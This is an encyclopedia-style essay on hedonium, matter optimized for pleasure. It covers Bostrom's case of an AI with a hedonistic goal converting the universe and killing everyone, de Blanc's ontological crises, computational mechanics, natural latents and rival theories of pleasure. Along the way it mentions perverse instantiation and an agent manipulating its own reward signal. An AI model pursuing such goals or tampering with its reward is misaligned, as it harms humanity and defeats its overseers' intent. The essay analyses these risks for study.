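# Hedonium: Maximizing the Minimal Physical or Functional Basis of Pleasure

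## What hedonium is and why it is disputed

Hedonium is a hypothetical kind of matter organized to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. Nobody has made any or knows what it would look like. Philosophers and AI theorists discuss it because a fairly short chain of reasoning leads from the ordinary-sounding view that pleasure is good to the project of turning everything within reach into hedonium.

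The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known version of that reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he discusses whether programmers could control a very capable AI by writing its goal down explicitly. The goal of maximizing the expected balance of pleasure over pain in the world fits in one sentence, but someone still has to specify how the machine recognizes pleasure and pain. That may mean settling some old problems in the philosophy of mind and then turning the answer into code. Bostrom writes that an AI with hedonism as its final goal would aim to tile the universe with hedonium, that is, to fill the available matter with copies of one kind of system. It might build hardware that computes as efficiently as matter allows and run digital minds on it in states of euphoria.

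The machine then reduces the resources each mind needs. It might keep the reward circuitry but omit faculties such as memory, perception and language, and simulate the minds coarsely, without their lower-level neuronal processes. It might also replace repeated computations with calls to a lookup table (a store of answers worked out in advance) and let many minds share most of their machinery. By the machine's definition of pleasure, none of these changes reduces pleasure, so the same resources can produce much more of it.

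Bostrom says it is unclear whether this result would be desirable. He also worries that the machine's test for whether a physical process generates pleasure might be wrong. In that case, the machine could remove what made the process worth having while making it more efficient, and fill the universe with unconscious computation, which he compares to a smiley-face sticker photocopied trillions of times. The machine's test would count the outcome as a success whether the galaxies held real bliss or nothing of value.

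### Four words for optimized matter

The literature has a small family of words ending in "-onium", and writers do not always keep them apart.

- *Computronium* is matter organized to compute as efficiently as possible. It is the raw material in Bostrom's case.
- *Utilitronium* is matter organized to yield the most of whatever a given agent's goal assigns value to, pleasure or not.
- *Hedonium* is matter organized to yield the most pleasure per unit of resources. Older texts also say "orgasmium".
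- *Dolorium* is its counterpart, organized to yield the most pain per unit of resources.

Computronium is the oldest of these terms with a clear written record. It was in use by November 1998, when someone on a futurist mailing list asked whether the word was new and Leitl (1998) replied with a passage by Norman Margolus about computers built as crystalline arrays of identical elements.

Utilitronium came up in comments on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, before anyone wrote a definition. PeerInfinity (2010), a pseudonymous editor of the forum's wiki, created an entry for it on June 7, 2010, and noted that the concept was hard to find with a search engine. The standard illustration, which dates from those first days, is that utilitronium is paperclips for an agent that wants only paperclips.

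Accounts differ on who introduced the word "hedonium". The EA Forum's *Hedonium*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote about it in 2012, but the word was in use by 2010. On June 9 of that year, a wiki editor called PeerInfinity noted that "hedonium" and "orgasmium" already redirected to the utilitronium page. Another editor objected to the redirect because orgasmium has to experience something, while utilitronium need not be sentient. The wiki later gave the substance its own entry, first titled "Orgasmium" and later renamed "Hedonium".

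Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, defined hedonium as computronium optimized for maximum pleasure per unit of energy, and dolorium as the same thing for pain. He asked whether the two would be equally energy-efficient, and expected by default that they would. He also explained why both should matter to anyone who adds up pleasures. Life on Earth uses a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, and animal nervous systems use less still. If a civilization spread through the galaxy and used even a modest share of its resources for hedonium or dolorium, all human and animal experience on Earth would be negligible in the total.

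Readers will mostly meet the remaining phrase, "utilitronium shockwave", in the work of David Pearce, a philosopher who argues for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. The phrase's origin is unclear, since the wiki linked to it in June 2010 without naming a source. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) writes that classical utilitarians might be obliged to launch self-replicating probes that convert matter into utilitronium as they spread across the galaxy, and then the surrounding clusters of galaxies, at close to the speed of light. Pearce uses "utilitronium" to mean matter optimized for raw bliss, so his shockwave is a wave of hedonium.

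### The ideas the argument uses

Hedonism about value is the view that pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake and pain the only thing bad for its own sake. If a man's colleagues laugh at him behind his back, but he never finds out and they never treat him any worse for it, a hedonist would say he has lost nothing, because his life feels the same to him as it would have otherwise. Many people think he has still lost something, and so they reject hedonism in this sense.

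Total utilitarianism says that an agent should prefer the action that produces the largest sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. On this view, a couple who have a child make the world better if the child's life goes well on balance and nobody else is worse off for it. The child's well-being counts even though the child did not exist beforehand. This matters here because the euphoric minds in Bostrom's case do not exist until the machine builds them. Hedonistic (or classical) utilitarianism combines total utilitarianism with hedonism, so it counts well-being as pleasure minus pain. It is the position people usually have in mind when they argue about hedonium.

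A world model is the set of states and objects that an agent uses to predict and evaluate. A commuter's world model contains stations, lines and departure times, but not the voltages that move the train.

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each state of a world model, higher for states the agent prefers. The commuter might give 10 to being home by six and 4 to being home by eight. The function covers only what is in the model, so it assigns no number to the 750 volts in the third rail. In Bostrom's account, a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness needs a utility function that captures happiness, and for that the machine's model has to contain happiness or something that stands for it.

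A realizer is a physical system that has the structure, or performs the function, that defines something. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch are both realizers of timekeeping, though they share almost no parts and the quartz watch is much cheaper to make.

### Translating, stripping and multiplying

With these terms in hand, the route to hedonium takes three steps.

An agent starts with a utility function over an everyday model of the world, in which people enjoy dinners and suffer from toothaches, and it assigns higher utility to the dinners. The agent then learns neuroscience or physics, and its new model contains cells and currents but no dinners or enjoyment. *Translating* means finding a map from states of the new model to states of the old one, so that the old utility function can score the new states. For example, the map might count certain activity in certain tissue as Anna enjoying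 her soup. The agent believes it has discovered what the good thing is made of, and has not deliberately changed its mind about what is good.

*Stripping* follows from how such a map works, because whatever the map leaves out makes no difference to the score. If the score depends only on activity in the reward circuitry, Anna's memory of last week and the taste of the soup can be removed without changing it. The core of pleasure is what remains once everything unnecessary according to a given theory is gone. Theories that define pleasure as a bare feeling therefore disagree about what hedonium is with theories that define it as an attitude toward something.

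*Multiplying* is arithmetic. Suppose the agent has R joules to spend, and one copy of some design costs c joules and yields h units of pleasure. The agent can afford R/c copies, so the total is

R × h/c.

The budget R is the same whatever the agent builds, so the best design is the one with the highest h/c, which is Shulman's pleasure per unit of energy. Suppose a complete simulated person needs 1,000 joules for one pleasant moment, and a stripped-down realizer needs 1 joule for an equally pleasant one. The same budget then produces a thousand times as much pleasure in the stripped-down form, so an agent that maximizes total pleasure will use the whole budget on that design.

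Each step rests on its own assumption, and a person can reject one while accepting the others. Someone who cares only that existing people are happy has no reason to make many copies of whatever produces pleasure. Someone who values friendship or knowledge alongside pleasure has a reason not to strip away everything except pleasure. *Utilitronium* (Vladimir_Nesov, PeerInfinity and ignoranceprior) makes the general point that no homogeneous organization of matter is optimal for more complex values. A hedonistic utilitarian who accepts both the stripping and the copying in principle can still think that a particular machine has misidentified the basis of pleasure and is about to mass-produce something that has no experience.

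### Mistranslation or faithful consequence

Suppose the agent carries all this out. One can read the outcome in two ways.

One objection is that hedonium fails to capture what people meant when they said they valued pleasure. They were talking about people enjoying their lives, and hedonium keeps at most a fragment of that. It might keep nothing, as in Bostrom's picture of unconscious computation, or it might contain real pleasure in every cubic centimeter but lack whatever else people cared about when they used the word. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying a goal as stated in a way that the people who set it did not intend. LessWrong's entry on hedonium records the argument that opponents usually draw from this: hedonium is undesirable, so the things people value for their own sake cannot all reduce to happiness or some simple analogue of it.

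On the other reading, pleasure was what had value all along, and ordinary lives were an inefficient way of producing it. Hedonium looks strange only because nobody had worked out what valuing pleasure implied once technology removed the old limits. Pearce calls converting the world into utilitronium a disguised implication of classical utilitarianism, an ethic first designed for legislators who had no such option. In forum postings collected in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), he says the outcome is on the face of it inescapable for anyone who applies that ethic on a cosmological scale. He does not treat this as purely good news. He writes that if he expected a sudden explosion of machine intelligence and did not especially want to become utilitronium, he might regard AI researchers who are classical utilitarians as a source of severe existential risk. *Hedonium is AI Alignment*,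 an essay on LessWrong, defends the faithful reading more enthusiastically and without appealing to objective value. It claims that hedonium matches what people want, and that they come to see this as they understand it better.

Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give the fact that most people recoil from hedonium. If it mistranslates what people value, their recoil is evidence, however clumsily expressed, that something they care about is missing. Defenders who think the translation is faithful need another explanation. Pearce suggests that people anticipate a loss of self. If someone's matter were turned into undifferentiated bliss, the bliss would intuitively no longer be theirs, whereas raising their everyday mood would leave most of their memories and values in place. Against this worry, he notes that hardly anyone complains of losing their sense of identity during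 an orgasm or wishes it were shorter.

Accepting the faithful reading does not settle what to do. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes for the sake of argument that hedonistic consequentialism is true and that the AI knows it. An action is then right only if no other feasible action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI may still convert the accessible universe into hedonium, and everyone would probably die, since simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom would be inclined to prefer a compromise in which the AI converts a hundred billion other galaxies into hedonium but preserves the Milky Way for humans, animals and their descendants. This would sacrifice about one part in a hundred billion of the possible good. He grants that anyone who chooses this is not putting morality first unconditionally, but he thinks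 the choice is consistent with giving morality great weight.

Pearce suggests a similar compromise, in which a utilitronium shockwave starts outside the region where people live. He calls it theoretically inelegant but workable, because most objectors would not care what happened to distant inert matter, just as they would not mind today if a rock on the far side of the Moon turned into utilitronium.

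In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2014) doubts that the bargain is as moral as Bostrom makes it sound. The other galaxies become hedonium under both plans, so the chooser decides only what happens in the Milky Way. Choosing the preserve might mean 10^24 thriving beings there instead of 10^45 even happier ones. If hedonistic consequentialism is true, that choice would be far worse than every other immoral act ever carried out on Earth. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and admits that he does not know what he would do in that position, but he objects to the appeal to fractions, which he likens to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive and well.

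## How the value of an experience is carried into a new world model

An agent whose utility function is about people enjoying things cannot apply it directly to a model made of cells or particles. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an "ontology" is a world model. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. This goal is easy to specify because temperature depends on how atoms move. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It cannot plan until it finds a way to score the states of the new model.

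De Blanc keeps the agent's original utility function and looks for a systematic way to apply it to the new states. A programmer could avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. An agent whose goal is the signal itself may try to manipulate whatever produces it.

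### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc uses a map φ from states of the new model, O₁, to states of the old model, O₀. If U is the old utility function, the translated one is U∘φ, which applies φ to a new state and then U to the resulting old state.

The correspondence is often uncertain, so φ assigns a probability to each old state, and the agent averages the old states' scores, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose φ matches a pattern of cell activity to "Anna enjoys her soup" with probability 0.7 and to "Anna eats without noticing" with probability 0.3. If U scores those old states 10 and 2, the pattern's score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6.

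The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants a rule that works even when the programmers cannot read the new model. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a state that depends, with some randomness, on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor reading that depends on the current state. φ should not depend on the names of the states. If the two models have the same structure, φ should pair their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so.

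To measure closeness he introduces a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse. The agent can now make a prediction in two ways. It can use O₁ directly to predict what follows an action, or it can translate its state into O₀, predict there, and translate the answer back. Good maps make the two answers agree. They also work in the opposite direction, and they preserve the sensor readings. De Blanc picks the pair of maps that minimizes the total disagreement:

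Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here Tˣ is the table of probabilities for moving between states when the agent takes action x, and A is the table of sensor readings for each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when an approximation matches the true probabilities and grows as the approximation gives less probability to what actually happens. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix multiplication impossible. The version above follows de Blanc's verbal description.)

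This formula depends only on predictions, not on U, so two agents with opposite goals would arrive at the same φ. If a distinction matters to an agent's values but doesn't affect any prediction, the procedure does nothing to preserve it.

### A corridor with one location too many

In de Blanc's test case, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four locations. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. Its sensor shows only whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The agent then learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc thinks the intuitive goal is still the right end. He adds that one step short of it is just about defensible, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

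His program started from random maps and adjusted them little by little to reduce the disagreement. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

| Old location | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how one new location maps onto the old ones. The new ends map to the old ends, and the new middle is split about evenly between the two old interior locations. Since U is 1 only for old location 4, the five new locations get values of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent walks to the right end as before. If it had wanted to stand in old location 3 instead, φ would be the same, and the agent would now assign a value of 1 to new location 4 and 0.496 to the middle.

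The fit is imperfect because a corridor of four locations cannot behave exactly like a corridor of five. An agent that moves right from new location 2 will certainly arrive in new location 3. To predict this through the old model, the agent translates new location 2 to old location 2, moves right to old location 3, and translates back. But φ⁻¹ sends old location 3 to new location 3, the true outcome, with probability only 0.283, and to new location 4 with probability 0.715.

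De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting information. This is true at the ends of the corridor. But an agent that starts in the middle of the new model returns there with probability 0.276 and otherwise nearly always lands on a neighboring location, so the maps mostly erase the difference between the middle and its neighbors.

That loss is harmless here, because none of those places is the agent's goal. The example is also easy because the goal coincides with a sensor reading, whereas enjoyment has no sensor reading of its own. Even in this small corridor, the search found several local optima (maps that no small adjustment improves), so an agent might settle on a different translation depending on where its search began.

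### Equal scores for every realizer of the same old state

Whatever φ erases, U∘φ ignores. If φ sends two new states a and b to the same old state, or to the same probabilities over old states, then

U(φ(a)) = U(φ(b))

whatever U is. Recall the complete simulated person who needs 1,000 joules for a pleasant moment and the stripped-down realizer that needs 1. If φ sends both to "someone enjoys soup", both get the same score. Rewriting U cannot change this, because U takes only old states as input. An agent that prefers the whole person needs a different φ, or a new term in its goal that refers directly to the new model. As long as the scores are equal, cost can decide which realizer the agent builds.

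An everyday model probably has no separate state for enjoyment without a body or a memory, since everyone it describes has both. The agent still has to map the stripped-down realizer to one or more states in the old model, because the probabilities in each column of φ add up to 1 and de Blanc's method has no row for "nothing like this in the old model".

φ does not necessarily map the realizer to enjoyment. De Blanc's criterion compares transitions and sensor readings, and by those measures a device that never speaks or reaches for a spoon is more similar to furniture than to Anna. An agent will pursue hedonium only if its φ ties enjoyment to some inner process, regardless of everything around that process. Whether φ may do this depends on what a translation has to preserve.

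### Pasts that predict the same future

If prediction is the only thing a state is for, there is an exact answer to how little the state can contain. It comes from computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store information about their past. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, call two pasts equivalent when they give every possible future the same probability:

P(future | past) = P(future | past′) for every future.

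A causal state is a complete set of pasts that are equivalent in this way. Suppose a machine prints a string of 0s and 1s. After a 1 it always prints a 0, and after a 0 it prints either symbol with equal probability. The machine could have printed any of infinitely many strings so far, but only the last symbol affects what comes next. The process therefore has two causal states, and an observer who remembers which one the machine is in needs no other information about the past to predict what comes next.

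Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal state predicts the future as well as the entire past does, so past and future are independent given the causal state. They also prove that no equally good predictor uses less memory. If a predictor groups pasts from two different causal states into one state, its forecast blends two different forecasts, which leaves more uncertainty than knowing which one applies. So every state of an equally good predictor must lie inside a single causal state, apart from pasts that have probability zero. The predictor's state therefore determines the causal state, which means the predictor stores at least as much information. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) calls the causal state by its standard statistical name, a minimal sufficient statistic for prediction.

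The proofs assume that the observer knows the exact probabilities and that these do not change over time. "Minimal" also depends on how much of the future the observer wants to predict. If two pasts give the same probabilities for the next ten symbols but different probabilities after that, they belong to different causal states. An observer who wants to predict only the next ten symbols can merge those states and store less information.

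This already lets us ignore much of the detail in Anna's brain. Two brain histories belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same forecast of everything she will do, even if the brain activity was very different. But the state contains much more than pleasure, because it includes everything else that helps to predict what she will do, such as her hunger and whether she has missed her bus. To isolate pleasure, we have to specify which observations it is supposed to explain.

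### When one agent can compute another's concept

Two models can make identical predictions with different latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when a concept in one model carries over to the other. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with a latent variable. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent can be computed from Bob's, whichever one he uses.

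Write Λ for a latent. Two conditions matter:

- *Mediation*: given Λ, the observations X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for all the dependence between them.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which an experimenter can estimate very precisely from any one chunk of the gas. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in one chunk carry almost no information about the motions in another chunk some distance away. De Blanc's agent with the temperature goal can therefore recover temperature from its quantum model, even if that model has no explicit variable for it, as long as the model makes the same predictions as the old one about two separate chunks of gas and explains all the dependence between them.

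The translatability theorem assumes that the agents agree on the probabilities of the two observations and that each agent's latent mediates between those observations. Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

*Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier forum post by the same pair, describes a mediating latent as a pipe between the observations. This analogy is the easiest way to see one half of the proof. Bob's latent is the pipe, so whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through it. Either observation determines Alice's latent, so X₁ and X₂ have it in common, and Bob's latent must contain it.

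For the other half, suppose Alice has her guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, and it therefore satisfies the redundancy condition.

It follows that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains at least the information in it. But many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity has the same value whether one computes it from X₁ or from X₂, and the observations are independent given that value. Most interesting cases are approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the redundancy error as the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing one observation. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

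### A report and a later choice

Suppose Anna tries a dish and reports whether she enjoyed it, 1 for yes and 0 for no. A week later she chooses whether to have it again, and an observer scores that 1 or 0 as well. Each value turns up half the time, and report and choice agree 95% of the time:

| | Choice 1 | Choice 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| Report 0 | 0.025 | 0.475 |

Let Alice take the report as her latent for pleasure. Mediation holds exactly, for the same reason that Bob could use X₁ above. Redundancy holds exactly for the report, which of course determines itself. It holds only roughly for the choice, which misses the report one time in twenty. The uncertainty that remains is

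−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits.

Now let Bob explain the same table with any latent B that mediates exactly. Given B, the choice adds no information about the report. So the uncertainty about the report given B equals the uncertainty given B and the choice together, and this cannot exceed the uncertainty given the choice alone. Bob's latent therefore leaves at most 0.29 of the original 1 bit. (Wentworth and Lorell's general bound, which doubles the redundancy error, would allow 0.57.)

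For instance, Bob might believe in a hidden feeling from which the report and the choice each differ 2.6% of the time, independently of each other. The report and the choice would then show the same 95% agreement. Knowing the hidden feeling leaves about 0.17 bits of uncertainty about the report, which is within the limit. Anna's hidden feeling is a slightly better natural latent than her report, since each observation leaves only 0.17 bits of uncertainty about the feeling.

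No exact natural latent exists here. All four cells of the table have some probability, so the only quantity Bob could always compute identically from either observation is a constant. A constant carries no information, so it cannot explain why report and choice usually agree. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives the general rule that when every combination of outcomes has some probability, an exact natural latent can exist only if the observations are already independent.

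The guarantee weakens quickly as agreement falls. At 75% agreement, the redundancy error is 0.81 bits, and Bob's latent might leave Alice knowing almost nothing about the report. More data helps. If Anna reports three times on the same feeling and her mistakes are independent, the majority of her reports fails to match Bob's hidden feeling only about 0.2% of the time, and about 0.02 bits of uncertainty remain.

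### What the pleasure was about

The table records only whether Anna enjoyed something. Suppose her report and her later choice also show what she enjoyed. For example, she says "the soup was lovely" and later orders soup, or she praises a concert and later buys another ticket. Assume that soup and concerts come up equally often, and that her report and choice always concern the same one.

A latent that contains only "pleasure, yes or no" now fails. Even when we know that Anna was pleased, reports about soup still go with choices about soup. This leaves one full bit of dependence between the observations unexplained, so the latent does not mediate between them. Either observation determines the object of the pleasure, so by the pipe argument every exact mediator must contain that object. The natural latent becomes the pair (pleased or not, soup or concert). With twenty possible objects, its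 second part would need twenty possible values.

What counts as minimal therefore depends on the observations someone chose at the start, much as the size of a causal state depends on how much of the future an observer wants to predict. An agent may be justified in removing the taste of the soup from its concept of pleasure if it records only smiles and approach movements, but not if it attends to what people say about their pleasures. The theorem applies in both cases and doesn't determine which observations to use.

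This gap is practical as well as philosophical. In a review posted beneath *Natural Latents: The Math*, a reader complains that the work does not explain clearly how to pick the observations out of a general stream of data. The reviewer adds that an agent with plenty of computing power might replace a coarse concept such as "tree" with a complete catalog of kinds of tree. The coarse concept would still be computable from the catalog, but it might be hard to find there. Pleasure could likewise be computable from a detailed model of the brain but hard to find in it.

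### A device that neither reports nor chooses

Suppose that in every person studied, two brain processes, F and G, always occur together and reliably accompany reports of pleasure and later choices. Alice identifies pleasure with F, and Bob with G. Because F and G have the same value for every person on record, each agent can compute the other's latent without error, and the theorem holds.

Then an engineer builds a device that has F but lacks G, cannot report anything, and has no choices to make. Alice's translation gives it a pleasure of 1 and Bob's gives it 0, although they have never disagreed about a report or choice. This is consistent with the theorem, because its premises concern the probabilities of certain observations and the device produces none of them. Wentworth and Lorell expressly allow their agents to disagree about anything else. Causal states have the same limitation, since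 under Shalizi and Crutchfield's uniqueness theorem, equally small and equally good predictors can differ about pasts that have probability zero.

Counting silence as a third possible report and inaction as a third possible choice doesn't close the gap. Redundancy requires each observation alone to determine the latent, so everything silent and inactive would get the same latent value. This would include the device, a stone, and a completely paralyzed patient who is enjoying the radio.

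Hedonium might well be a device of this kind, since speech and choice use energy and Bostrom's machine removes whatever its definition of pleasure does not require. The guarantee that made the translation trustworthy for people would then not extend to hedonium. The lack of a guarantee would not show that hedonium feels nothing, so whether the agent has made a mistake depends on further argument.

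### Three meanings of "minimal"

People on both sides of the argument call hedonium the minimal form of pleasure, and they can mean at least three things by it.

They may mean the *least information*, measured in bits, needed to explain something. Causal states and natural latents are minimal in this sense. They may mean the *smallest sufficient brain basis*, the least tissue or activity that is enough for pleasure in an animal like a human, which has to be found by experiments on brains. Or they may mean the *realizer that uses the least energy* per copy.

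The pendulum clock and the quartz watch show how much these can differ. The time of day to the nearest minute takes one of 1,440 values, so it contains about 10.5 bits. The smallest sufficient part of a pendulum clock is the weight, gears and pendulum, which still keep time after a clockmaker removes the case and chimes. Removing parts will not turn the clock into the cheaper quartz watch.

In the same way, Anna's pleasure, modeled as a latent variable between her report and her choice, contains one bit. A light switch also stores one bit and takes few resources to build, but nobody concludes that a wall of light switches feels pleasure. To get from the one-bit variable to a system that realizes pleasure, we need to know what makes a system a case of pleasure, and theories of pleasure differ on this.

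## What different theories of pleasure would leave as its core

When Anna enjoys her soup, she also tastes something, has a body, wants another spoonful, and believes that she is having lunch. To work out what hedonium needs, an engineer can remove these things one at a time and check whether a given definition of pleasure still applies. The results differ greatly between definitions, and some look nothing like bliss.

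### A feeling, or a tone that other feelings have

On the simplest theory, pleasure is one particular feeling that soup, concerts and massages cause in different ways. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, calls this the felt-quality theory. Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, finds a clear version in Jeremy Bentham. On Moen's reading of Bentham, a pleasant experience has a qualitative component, which differs between soup and a concert, and a hedonic component, which differs only in amount.

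If Bentham was right that pleasure is a feeling separable from the experience it accompanies, an engineer could remove the taste of soup and keep the pleasure that came with it. Hedonium would then be a feeling of pleasure with no taste, sound or thought attached, plus whatever is needed for someone to feel it.

Moen doubts that human experience comes in two parts like this. Someone who jams a finger feels one thing, pain in the finger, rather than a neutral sensation and a general drop in mood. Strong pleasure usually holds people's attention on what they are enjoying, whereas a separate feeling of pleasure should distract them from it. A person who eats chocolate while pinching a finger can feel mild pleasure and mild pain at once, which is hard to explain if people have only one overall level of pleasure or pain at a time.

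Moen proposes instead that pleasure and pain are opposite directions on a dimension along which experiences vary. He takes an analogy from Shelly Kagan, who compares pleasantness to the loudness of a sound. Loudness is a property of sounds, not a kind of sound, and nobody can play it by itself. On this view, there can be no pleasure without some other experience that is pleasant.

The core now has two parts, an experience and its pleasant tone. The engineer can't remove the content altogether but can look for content that takes fewer resources to produce, perhaps replacing the soup with an even sensation of warmth. It is unclear whether warmth can be as pleasant as soup. If pleasantness is like loudness, the engineer should be able to turn it up in any experience. But Moen also cites Karl Duncker, who thought that the taste of a wine simply is the pleasure of drinking it. If so, the amount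 of pleasure may depend on having that taste.

The usual objection to all felt-quality theories is that pleasures don't feel alike. Quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing one's child is happy seem to have no feeling in common. Moen replies that very different experiences can still vary along one dimension, just as very different sounds all vary in loudness. This explains how unlike pleasures *could* share a quality, but it is less helpful to someone like Heathwood, who looks for a common hedonic tone in his own experience and doesn't find one.

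### A sensation that its subject wants

According to Heathwood, what pleasures have in common is the subject's desire for the sensation, rather than a feature of the sensation itself. In his final definition, a sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given moment if and only if the subject at that moment wants, for its own sake, that very sensation to be occurring.

He adds each qualification to deal with a counterexample:

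- *For its own sake.* A man cleaning a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting, because it shows that the alcohol is working. The sting is still not a pleasure.
- *At that moment.* An adult longs for the sugary cereal he loved as a child, finally gets some, and finds it much too sweet. The earlier longing doesn't make the taste pleasant now.
- *That very sensation.* Someone might wish to be smelling roses while smelling them without realizing it. The wish isn't about the smell they are actually having, so they get no pleasure from it. Philosophers call a desire about a particular thing in this way a *de re* desire.

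On Heathwood's desire theory, the core contains a subject, a sensation, direct acquaintance with that sensation, and a desire aimed at it. It doesn't need memory or foresight, because the desire concerns only the present. It doesn't need language either, since Heathwood expects the theory to apply to rats. The sensation can be of any kind, because nothing in its own character makes it pleasant.

Heathwood quotes Derek Parfit's view that pleasures are greater the more their subjects want them. An engineer who measured pleasure this way would devote resources to strengthening the desire and very few to the sensation. Hedonium might then be a mind that feels a faint pressure and overwhelmingly wants to be feeling it.

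Moen objects that Heathwood's theory reverses the order of explanation. People want pancakes because pancakes are pleasant, but on Heathwood's theory that explanation seems to reduce to "I want them because I want them". Moen also quotes Andrew Moore's doubt that one joyless thing directed at another could add up to something joyful.

Heathwood admits that his side is the less intuitive one, which he says is a common drawback of reducing one thing to another. He thinks a modified form of the ordinary explanation still holds. To say that someone orders a beer because it will taste pleasant can mean that she orders it because she expects to want the taste once she has it. He also finds it easy enough to believe that the taste of Zoe's peach would not have been pleasant if she had not wanted it.

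Heathwood also discusses a harder case than peaches. In this example from Fred Feldman, a scientist makes himself dizzy for research and gradually comes to want the dizziness for its own sake. Feldman thinks the dizziness may still not be pleasant. Heathwood answers that wanting a sensation for its own sake means being attracted to it, which means liking it, which means finding it pleasant. He compares skeptics to his mother, who can't stand vindaloo but would be wrong to conclude that he doesn't enjoy it.

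But her son says that he enjoys it, while the scientist in Feldman's story never says that he enjoys the dizziness. He agrees that he took pleasure in it only in a dialogue that Heathwood writes for him, where each answer follows from his having wanted the feeling. Hedonium built to Heathwood's definition would be more like Feldman's scientist. The engineer would install a desire for a sensation that had no other appeal, and the definition would be the only reason to call the result pleasure.

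Heathwood's theory also changes what dolorium could be, because he concludes that unpleasantness is the morally important thing, not pain. He first defines pain as a sensation that its subject wants not to be having, but drops this definition because people want itches to stop without calling them painful. He then imagines Tina, a careful torturer who uses itchy sweaters, rotten food and breathlessness so that she never technically causes pain. By this standard, matter organized to itch as badly as possible would have everything people fear in dolorium.

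### Being pleased that something is the case

People can also take pleasure in facts. Heathwood writes that he is pleased the Red Sox won the World Series, although he notices no pleasant sensations as he says so. Feldman bases his account on this attitude of being pleased about something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, Feldman argues that the attitude need not feel like anything, but he also recognizes a sensory kind of pleasure that does. Heathwood reads him as explaining the sensory kind through the attitude, so that the taste of soup is pleasant to a person because she is pleased to be having it.

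If pleasure is an attitude, the engineer can remove sensations first. The core contains a subject, a representation of some state of affairs, and the attitude of being pleased about it. It also contains the belief that this state of affairs is real, because, as Heathwood notes, a person can want something to be so without believing that it is, but can't be pleased about it without believing it.

The state of affairs a person enjoys need not be real. In the encyclopedia's example, Al Gore might for a while have enjoyed his victory in the 2000 presidential election, although he did not win. The engineer therefore does not have to bring about the enjoyed events, because false beliefs about them are enough.

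In the earlier example of soup and concerts, a latent variable that explained Anna's reports and choices had to include what she was pleased about. The attitude in Feldman's theory also needs an object, but the object need not vary. Every copy could be pleased about the same thing, and the object that takes the fewest resources to represent is probably very simple. Hedonium might consist of a great many minds that believe only that something exists and take great pleasure in that fact.

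One version of Feldman's hedonism adjusts the value of each pleasure for truth. It would reduce the value of pleasure in an imaginary election victory, but not the value of delight that something exists, since something does exist. Another version adjusts for how much the object deserves to be enjoyed, which might reduce the value of taking so much delight in a trivial fact.

One objection is that some euphoria doesn't seem to be about anything. Defenders can reply that it has a vague object, such as life in general. The encyclopedia supports this with Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that she can think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, but she can't hit a man of no particular height. If the reply is right, hedonium would require fewer resources, because a vague object presumably takes less to represent than a detailed one.

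A second difficulty is more serious for anyone who wants to multiply pleasure. If the attitude need not feel like anything, its strength can't depend on how intense it feels. The theory needs another account of strength, because without one an engineer doesn't know how much pleasure a design yields.

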